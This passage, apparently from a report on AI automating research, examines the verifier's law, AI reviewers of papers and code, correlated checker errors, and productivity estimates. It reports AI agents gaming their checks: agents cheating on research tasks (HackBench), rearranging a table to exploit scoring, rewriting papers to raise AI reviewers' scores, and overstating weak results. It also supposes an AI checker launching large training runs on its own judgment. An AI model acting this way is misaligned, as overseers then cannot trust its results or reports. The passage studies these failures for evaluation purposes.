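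"Proportional" is imprecise because Wei gives no units for either quantity. The claim that AI will solve every easily verified task is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task needs more time. Wei is more specific about solvable problems with all five properties, which he expects AI to solve within a few years. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, a puzzle that AlphaEvolve worked on.

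The law fits code well if we account for the fourth property, how closely a check tracks quality. Test suites run quickly and take little compute, and models learned to pass them. But maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the fixes that passed, so the tests tracked quality only loosely. A model trained on those tests would get better at what they measure, but it could improve less at writing in good style and avoiding problems elsewhere in the program.

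Mathematics appears to be the law's greatest success, and Lean can check formal proofs quickly and almost perfectly. But AI systems may not have learned mathematics mainly by writing formal proofs. OpenAI's model for the unit-distance problem was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics, and many of the October manuscripts had no Lean proof when they came out. Models could have learned to reason by solving problems with easily checked answers, then applied that skill to long written proofs, which only experts can judge. If so, easy verification matters during training, but the benefits can spread to tasks that are much harder to verify.

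Visual questions are a problem for the law in the opposite way. A computer can instantly mark the answer to "how many mugs have no steam?", which is 4, and a company could produce such questions in large numbers, so by Wei's criteria models should have mastered them early. Yet they still make up most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, even though models can now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. The best models score 96% to 98% on a single try, so they may simply be mastering this task later than others. Even so, the order in which AI learns tasks can't depend only on how easy they are to check. It must also depend on how models take in images.

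Co-Scientist complicates the law further. Its suggestions for Penadés and Peltz were good even though checking a biological hypothesis is slow, costly and hard to repeat at scale. A model can learn a lot from reading what scientists have already tested, without running any experiments. The law is more convincing about testing the suggestions, because reading alone would not have shown which of the five liver drugs worked.

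For machine-learning research, the law predicts that agents will do best on tasks like Karpathy's five-minute loop or Anthropic's speed test, where a computer scores each attempt quickly, and worse on deciding whether a data filter will help a large model. This matches the earlier tests, in which agents achieved enormous speedups but wrote weak papers about open questions.

A team can also make a task easier to verify. Wei observes that some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make every later check quick. The filter team could write a script that displays a sample of deleted pages, counts how much text the filter removed, and compares the training settings of the two models, then reuse it for the next fifty filters. The script would show within minutes if an agent had cleaned only a tenth of the text, but it would not shorten the large training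 run.

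## Can AI systems do the checking?

The filter team's script can count deleted pages and compare training settings, but someone has to write it, read its output and decide what else could be wrong. An AI checker might do all of that, as well as read the agent's code, choose and run tests, and judge whether to believe the gain of 0.8 points. The generator-verifier gap is the difference between how well a system produces work and how well it judges work. If AI systems judge research much better than they produce it, people could hand over much of the checking to them, and companies could use their judgments to train better research agents.

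Developers have tried five main designs, often in combination.

| Design | What happens in the data-filter project | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code | The checker runs the agent's programs again and compares the scores | Invented or miscopied scores | A faulty scoring script, which repeats its mistake |
| Tracing claims | The checker links each statement in the draft to a line in the logs or code | A score with no run behind it | A poor experiment with accurate records |
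| A second model as reviewer | Another model reads the draft, and perhaps the code | Weak baselines, contradictions, overstated conclusions | Faults that the author and reviewer both overlook, or that only a new experiment would reveal |
| Several reviewers | Different models review the same work | Errors that only some of them overlook | Errors that they all overlook |
| Training on verdicts | Training rewards the agent for drafts that the reviewer accepts | Faults that the reviewer reliably detects | Faults that the reviewer misses, which training may encourage |

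### Rerunning the code and tracing the claims

Google's Science One Framework, or ScientistOne, relies mainly on tracing. As Meng and Pfister explained in July 2026, its principle is that every claim needs a recorded chain of evidence, and that the evidence must actually support the claim. The system writes a paper in four steps:

1. It drafts an outline in which each factual statement carries a tag pointing to its source, such as a line in an experiment log or a paper it has retrieved.
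2. A simple program confirms that the sources exist and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for problems that the program can't detect, such as contradictions and unfair baselines.
3. The system corrects the outline and repeats the checks until the outline passes or stops improving.
4. It turns the outline into a paper, and a "Claim Verifier" compares every statement with its source again, because rewording can introduce new errors.

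Google's CoE (Chain-of-Evidence) Audit, which Meng and colleagues used on their 75 papers, can check finished papers from any system. It reruns the code, compares it with the text and the task's rules, and searches for each reference in scholarly databases. The reference check gave the clearest result, finding that 42 of 201 references in papers from DeepScientist, a rival system, did not exist, while all 337 in papers from Google's system did. Google's system retrieves its references from a database, whereas DeepScientist relied on its model's memory.

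Numbers are harder to check this way. Of 639 numerical claims in Google's papers, 627 matched their sources, and most of the 12 apparent failures were the checker's own mistakes. But the checker accepts differences of up to 5%, so it would accept a score of 42.0% that cited a log entry of 41.2%. The rerun check also allows for noise of up to three standard deviations. With the filter team's standard deviation of 0.5 points, a rerun that scored 41.2% would still count as confirming 42.0%, even though the whole gain had disappeared. These tolerances are reasonable for finding invented scores but too wide for deciding whether a small improvement is real.

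A rerun can also fail for reasons unrelated to the research. Five of the 15 programs from another system, AutoResearchClaw, crashed during the audit because helper files were missing.

A complete record doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes agents that test medical hypotheses on heart and brain scans and save every plan, program and measurement. With leading models, the agents reached the right verdict on 81.4% of the hypotheses. The records help people find out what went wrong in the other cases, but someone still has to examine them.

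VERITAS has a rule that would help with the data filter. The software labels a result "underpowered" if it is not statistically significant and the study had less than an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. With one run per model, the filter team had only about a 17% chance of detecting a real gain of half a point, so VERITAS would reject the agent's claim without treating the filter as useless. The agents in the shadow evaluations needed a similar rule, because they presented weak negative results as findings.

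Most automated research systems do much less checking. Of the nine systems that Ding and colleagues rated as running the full research loop on their own, seven checked their work only by mechanical reruns. The developers of the eighth claimed a stronger check but had no outside confirmation. Only the ninth, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check.

### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

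In 2025, AI models were poor at finding serious errors in papers. The SPOT benchmark contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a listed one, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reported errors for each match. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

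Results are now much better, at least for mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single attempt, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 90%. The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, combines its reports on them, and searches the web to catch invented references.

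These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 21.1%, because Jayaram and colleagues used only some of the errors and graded the answers less strictly. The models may also have seen discussions of the retracted papers in training. A survey of authors who tried the tool before submitting to ICML is better evidence that it is useful. Of 733 respondents, 35% said it found a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% ran new experiments because of its comments. But only 65% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

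In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used 30 preprints that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models would not have seen them in training. They planted 357 errors, from a slightly wrong number to a conclusion that contradicted the abstract, and kept clean copies to measure false alarms. The table shows how many of the planted errors the main systems found.

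| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with tools | Detailed | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61% | 81% |
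| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | Built in | 71% | 77% |

Checking is itself a task that someone has to specify. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code only for a referee report, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' mathematics and numbers. It could also download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, a system that has to retrieve cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

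Usually fewer than 10% of complaints were false alarms, but the share was higher for some kinds of error. In the clean machine-learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false, so someone who acted on every complaint would introduce new mistakes.

The study also covered only errors that a reader could in principle find in the text or its sources. It did not test whether reviewers notice inadequate experiments or missing comparisons, or whether they catch faults that show only in the code and logs.

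Logs are difficult for AI checkers too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark of 169 logs from machine-learning projects in which an agent cheated. The typical log is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models, found an average of 73% of the cheating commands in each log, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the cheating. Another AI model had planted the cheating in 128 of the logs, so these results may not apply equally well to cheating that agents devise themselves. Every log contained cheating, so the benchmark can't measure how often a checker would accuse an honest agent.

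Companies already use AI to review code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. In a test on past changes, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. All of these bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. The company also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that the automated reviewer supplements human review but doesn't yet replace it.

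### Judging which faults matter

A reviewer has to find a paper's faults and decide whether they are fatal. The agents in the shadow evaluations had access to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues report that this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its objections to the paper on the alarm included Nguyen's main criticism, that a few failed attempts did not show that the approach was impossible.

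But the AI reviewer was too lenient. It usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also mixed fatal problems, such as hand-picked or artificial data, with many minor ones and didn't make clear which mattered most, so the agents treated them alike. In the data-filter project, a similar review might list the script's failure to clean most of the text among minor comments about an unclear graph and a missing reference.

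The agents also consulted outside reviewing tools. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave the recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent that can choose which reviews to believe can easily dismiss unfavorable ones.

Kirgis and colleagues think the repeated rejections suggest a generator-verifier gap, since the AI reviewer seemed able to identify poor papers by a similar agent. They also explain that this evidence is weak because both papers deserved rejection, so a program that always printed "reject" would have been right every time. The fifteen rounds add little because they involved revisions of the same two papers.

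Some models criticize nearly everything they review. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B found "clear errors" in almost every published article it read. A rejection is informative only if the reviewer accepts better papers. If a reviewer rejects 95% of weak papers and 90% of strong ones, for example, a rejection is almost no evidence that a paper is weak. A fairer test would also give the AI reviewer the human researchers' papers on the same two questions, without identifying who wrote each paper.

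*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports a larger study in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether its criticisms were correct, important and well supported, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms, but the AI reviewers could make at most five, which may have helped them by making them leave out weaker ones. The scientists still found that the AI reviewers tended to exaggerate minor problems, lost track of material in long papers and knew too little about the methods of particular subfields.

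### When two checkers miss the same errors

An obvious remedy is to add another reviewer, but how much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose a paper has 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20% of the first one's 20, so only 4 errors escape both. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all 20 escape. In general, if each checker misses a share $m$ of the errors and the correlation between their misses is $r$, the share that both miss is

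$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for pairs of reviewers on the astrophysics papers. If each checker misses 20% of errors ($m = 0.2$), both miss about 8% of errors at a correlation of 0.27 and about 13% at 0.54.

The correlation of 0.27 is between the misses of Skepthical and those of the version of Claude Code with detailed instructions. Separately, they missed 29% and 39% of the errors, so together they would have missed about 17%. For citations and numbers, the correlation was close to zero, which makes sense because Skepthical reads the cited papers, while Claude Code tends to write scripts. The filter team would probably gain more by combining a model that reads the code with one that inspects deleted pages than by asking two similar models to read the draft. It would also have to deal with both checkers' false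 alarms.

Several studies suggest that AI checkers share too many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. More accurate models could therefore each miss fewer errors but be less independent as checks on one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI system built to make judgments. The two kinds still tended to be wrong about the same cases, so combining them helped little.

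AI reviewers of scientific papers also repeat each other's points more than human reviewers do. In the study of Nature-family papers, 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers. Some overlap may be useful, since two reviewers should both notice a fatal flaw. But a panel of AI reviewers probably provides less variety than its size suggests, and an editor might mistake agreement among its members for independent confirmation.

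*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains why more agreement can't solve this. Disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong, but if they all consistently make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to notice. For example, if the agent treats the best of ten filtered runs as a fair comparison with one unfiltered run, reviewers trained on similar material may do the same.

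*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Prompting the models with a word or phrase that signals a correction removed most of the difference. The models were older than today's, but the result suggests that a fresh copy of the same model can be a useful reviewer when the original has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it. A fresh copy helps less if the model misunderstands what counts as a fair experiment.

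### Writing for the reviewer

A reviewer's verdict is a proxy metric, so an agent can improve it without improving the research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote 60 papers. For each of three AI reviewers, the rewriting raised more scores than it lowered. Based on an analysis of the edits, the paper attributes the increases to gaming rather than better research. A clearer draft might similarly get the filter team a better review even if no one had trained another model.

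Training an agent on such verdicts could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts, of which 10 are sound. The reviewer accepts all 10 and catches 80% of the flawed ones, so it also accepts 18 flawed drafts. Of the 28 drafts that earn a reward, 64% are flawed. Training would strengthen good research habits but also whatever helped the 18 flawed drafts get past the reviewer. As the agent learned to avoid the faults the reviewer notices, a larger share of its remaining faults would be ones the reviewer misses, so the catch rate would fall below 80%.

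In discussing HackBench, Li, Jin and colleagues similarly argue that any cheating a checker misses corrupts training when developers use automatic scores as rewards.

Selecting agents by their scores doesn't always encourage cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's scaffold (the software around the model) and kept versions that scored well. On a separate set of programming tasks, the original agent cheated in 55% of cases, a later version in 32%, and a human-designed agent in 39%. This is encouraging, but the system did not train the model itself on a reviewer's opinions, and a rate of 32% is still far too high to use the results unchecked.

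### Checking the checker

People who rely on an AI checker need to know how often it is wrong, but the tests that measure this can also contain errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references, reports that an audit of its labels found 27 supposedly invented papers that were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 as invented, and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. The old labels would have counted these mistakes as correct detections, giving Sonnet more credit than Opus on those papers.

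AI judges also do much of the grading in these studies. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, three models decided whether each review had identified a planted error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. In Google's audit, one DeepScientist program rearranged a table's values to exploit the scoring system. Only two of the five AI judges flagged it, so it passed by majority vote and does not appear in the audit's count of violations.

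People can test a checker's reliability without repeating every check by planting known faults in some projects, leaving others intact, and seeing what it reports. The filter team could use old projects and change a few so that the script cleans only part of the text or the training data includes test questions. The team would need many planted faults to estimate the checker's detection rate precisely. If it caught 9 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it caught 90 of 100, the range would be about 82% to 95%. Even then, the checker might do worse on the faults that agents actually produce.

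Planted faults could also make it easier to train models to check research. A company can insert a sign error or a leaked test set into thousands of projects, and it knows the right answer each time without asking an expert. This gives a model the quick, reliable feedback that Wei's verifier's law requires. Such training doesn't guarantee a good reviewer, however. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, two small open models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing each found less than 3% of the errors, while general-purpose models found far more. The two models' small size may explain much of the gap.

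There are other reasons to expect AI checking to improve. The best general-purpose models in these tests predate the latest releases, and clearer instructions alone brought large gains. AI reviewers can also catch subtle experimental faults. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested detected from a machine-learning paper's text that its training and test data were not independent. The test covered only one paper, but this fault is one of the most important to catch in machine-learning research.

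A model can even find faults in its own work. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks and used the same model to review them. Models scored almost perfectly on one benchmark, which could have meant that the questions were too easy. The reviewer read the files and found that they gave away the answers, which the scores alone could not have shown.

This supports a limited generator-verifier gap. An AI system can notice a leaked answer that it failed to prevent, partly because finding a leak requires looking in the right file. It is harder to judge whether a benchmark measures something worthwhile, or whether an experiment on small models justifies using a filter on a large one. In the second case, an AI checker could decide that the evidence is too weak and launch the larger runs itself. This would save the team time, but the runs would take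 just as much computing power.

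## How far do these two limits slow research down?

Amdahl's law gives the effect on a whole project when an agent speeds up only the middle:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, $s$ is how many times faster that work gets, and $S$ is the speedup of the whole project.

Suppose the data-filter project would take the team 100 hours without agents: 15 to frame the question, 70 to write code, run experiments and draft the results, and 15 to check them. If an agent makes the middle ten times faster, the 70 hours become 7 and the project takes 37:

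$$S = \frac{1}{0.3 + 0.7/10} \approx 2.7$$

A much better agent would save little more time. If the middle ran a hundred times faster, the project would take 30.7 hours, and even if the middle were instant, it would take 30, a speedup of 3.3 times. The team would save more time by keeping the first agent and cutting the ends from 30 hours to 20, which would bring the project down to 27 hours.

The law assumes that the team does the same project in the same way as before. But with agents, people write more code and run more experiments, so the real gain can be smaller or larger than it predicts.

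### More output to check

Suppose the agent produces three times as much code and three times as many results as the team would have, and someone has to check all of it. Checking then takes 45 hours instead of 15, the whole project takes 67 hours, and the speedup falls from 2.7 to 1.5. If checking time grew more than about fivefold, the project would take longer than without the agent.

The team gets a more reliable answer for its 67 hours if the additional runs are repeated seeds that it needed anyway. But if they are near-duplicates that an agent produced because doing so took it no effort, they only add to the team's work.

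Code output per engineer at Anthropic has grown eightfold since 2024. Someone there who used to spend one hour of an eight-hour day on review would now need the whole day to keep up, reviewing at the same speed. Anthropic points out that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency that summarized the company's account, says this has already happened.

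A company can respond by giving some of the reviewing to an AI system, as Anthropic has, or by letting people read less of the code. Reading less saves time at first but can cause delays later. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

### When handing over a task saves time

For a single task, the two ends matter in a different way, because the agent may fail and the person may have to start again. If a person keeps trying until the agent succeeds, delegation saves time when

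$$\frac{t_{\text{specify}} + t_{\text{check}}}{p} < t_{\text{self}}$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on each attempt and $t_{\text{self}}$ is the time the person would need to do the task alone. The division by $p$ is there because an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average.

Suppose a task would take someone on the filter team three hours to do and needs half an hour to specify. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of about this length unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The table shows how much human time delegating the task would take on average at those two success rates and at a higher one.

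| Time to check each attempt | 23% success | 46% success | 75% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| A quarter of an hour | 3.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.0 hour |

At a 46% success rate, the team loses time if each check takes an hour but saves almost half its time if each check takes fifteen minutes. Halving the time people spend on specifying and checking has the same effect as doubling the agent's success rate, so a company could save as much time with better test scripts as with a much better model.

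The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that a failed attempt takes as long to specify and check as a successful one, and that the check is always correct. It also assumes that the person does nothing useful with a failed attempt and loses nothing by waiting.

Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic, because a researcher can often rescue an attempt with a one-sentence correction and can hand over a second task while the first is running. Others are too optimistic. An agent that fails because it misunderstands the task will probably fail again, so the second attempt has a lower chance of success than the first. A researcher might sensibly give up after one failure and do the work alone. The task would then take an average of 3.1 hours with the long check and 2.4 with the short one. The break-even point stays the same, though, because one attempt saves time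 on average only if it takes less than $p \times t_{\text{self}}$, which is the same inequality rearranged.

The assumption about checking is the most dangerous one for research. If someone only glances at the table of scores for five minutes, the formula shows that delegation saved a lot of time, even if the script cleaned only a tenth of the text. The mistake shows up months later, when the filter fails to help the large model.

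### What productivity studies have found

The best-known experiment on whether AI tools save time found that they slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later note on the trial (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

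The trial tested models now several generations old, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence comes from asking people how much faster they are.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and its time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Developers' preference for working with AI was also a problem, because the experiment will underestimate how useful the tools are if the people who benefit most refuse to work without them. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it called its data very weak evidence of how much.

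Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable). The answers can differ because agents also do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic.

Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

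In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that a fourfold gain can mean very different things. He defines "serial labor acceleration" as how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to help the company as much as its AI tools do. A person can do this week's tasks four times faster while their serial labor acceleration is far below four, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic at the time it announced Mythos Preview was about 1.55.

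Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code instead of people's impressions. His note, which gives his own view and not METR's, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that agents help only with code. With a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, the gain in a researcher's output is

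$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding.

Kwa also considers the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every unit of thinking and checking goes with a fixed amount of code. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their code output, by spending all the time they saved on thinking and checking. An eightfold increase would be impossible. This is a problem for a rigid reading of Amdahl's law, at least at Anthropic, where people must be writing far more code for each hour they spend on everything else.

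They may be doing so without much benefit. Kwa lists examples of barely useful code that people at METR now generate, such as a web page that displays a project's dependencies, or code that redoes all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI-written code can also be longer for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as verbose as before, Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to about 2. His central estimate is 2.5, which is below the limit of 3.3 in the filter team's example.

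### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these studies measure the work that goes into research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure research output by examining whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

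The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the choice of models and methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic has probably sped up, but "twice as fast" is a rounded central estimate, and the true figure could be well below or above it.

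METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

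That evidence may exist, but outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed that the redacted material mattered to those conclusions and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who accepts the 80% is therefore relying mostly on METR's judgment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

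Some forecasters had expected a much smaller change. Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

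### How the pace can double while people hold the ends

METR's estimate covers only "well specified tasks". Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before on programming and mathematics problems, where a program scores each attempt, but no faster on choosing a research question. In METR's other November tests, the models failed to design useful evaluations, which suggests that progress may be uneven in this way. A doubling on AECI is good evidence about progress where checking is easy, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

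Even so, people at Anthropic made this progress while they were still setting the goals and deciding which results to trust. They may have done this partly by making each decision direct more work. A person who writes one brief and one scoring program can start hundreds of experiments, as Karpathy did. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns good research judgment, a researcher who spends nearly all day choosing directions can steer much more work than before.

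When experiments take little time and compute, researchers can also make up for weak judgment by running more of them. If one idea in ten works and a researcher can't tell which, a single test has a 10% chance of finding a good one, while ten tests have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post about METR's assessment, quotes an Anthropic researcher who says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. This works only if they can recognize a success, so it helps much more with speeding up a training program than with designing a filter whose effect on large models takes weeks to measure.

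The size of the gain is harder to reconcile with people doing the ends at their old pace. Redwood Research's post has a formula that connects labor to overall progress. Greenblatt supposes that progress in algorithms depends on labor $L$ and on the computing power for experiments $C$, and that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, while larger training runs account for the rest:

$$\text{pace of AI progress} \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

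Both $L$ and $C$ equal 1 without AI assistance. If AI makes researchers four times as fast at everything they do, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast. To double the rate of overall progress, AI would have to make researchers about 5.3 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. If the exponent on labor were 0.3 instead of 0.55, the same fourfold speedup would make overall progress only about 1.35 times as fast.

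Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. If labor and experiments matter equally, and only labor has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

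If people still spend 30 of a project's original 100 hours specifying tasks and checking outputs, labor can speed up at most 3.3 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up AI progress only about 1.6 times. For labor to speed up tenfold, people would have to spend 10 hours or fewer on this work.

Agents may already have shortened the ends that much by drafting plans, reviewing code and watching training runs, even if people still make the final decisions. Alternatively, the acceleration may be smaller than 2, which METR's interval allows, or it may not have come from labor alone. If the computing power for experiments also grew faster than its earlier trend, Greenblatt's formula gives a doubling from 2.5 times the labor and 2.5 times the compute. A labor gain of 2.5 is Kwa's central estimate, and it is possible even if people still put in all 30 of their hours.

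### Compute as the limit

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for this last explanation. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but the compute that researchers use to test ideas is a separate budget. If AI lets researchers propose and code twice as many experiments, a sensible company gives them more chips to run those experiments. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Tadepalli attributes 55% of the joint effect to AI and 45% to compute. Applying AI's 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

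Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for each. If compute became much more expensive as the company used more of it, Anthropic would have added less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. The estimate comes from a model of what the company should have done, and Tadepalli doesn't have its actual budget for experiments.

The disagreement with METR may also be partly about what it means to attribute the gain to one cause. Without AI, most of the gain might have disappeared, because Anthropic would have had little reason to buy so many extra experiments if its researchers couldn't think of and code them quickly enough. But much of it would also have disappeared without the extra chips. 80% may be the right answer to whether AI set off the acceleration, while Tadepalli's figure is more useful for judging whether a shortage of chips could stop it.

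Staff at two companies seem to feel the limit. In Barlark's summary, an Anthropic researcher is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Ideas fall under one of Srinivasan's two limits, so this researcher names that limit alongside compute. At OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the agents. If a team's output followed a formula like Greenblatt's, those answers would imply an exponent of about 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labor. The formula is crude, but the answers suggest that researchers value a given share of their computing power at least as much as the same share of their colleagues.

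Some forecasts leave labor out entirely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress depends only on the compute for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. In this model, agents that specified tasks and checked outputs perfectly would not speed up progress unless they also made better use of each experiment. The paper adopts this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the calculations, so it can show what would follow if compute were the only limit but doesn't establish that this is true.

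Compute and checking are also hard to separate in machine learning. The filter team needs 26 small training runs to establish a gain of half a point, though a person might spend only an hour planning them and reading the results. If a company can't afford those runs, it is short of compute, but to its researchers the problem looks like a shortage of verification because they can't confirm the gain.

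### Weak execution, or no firm limit

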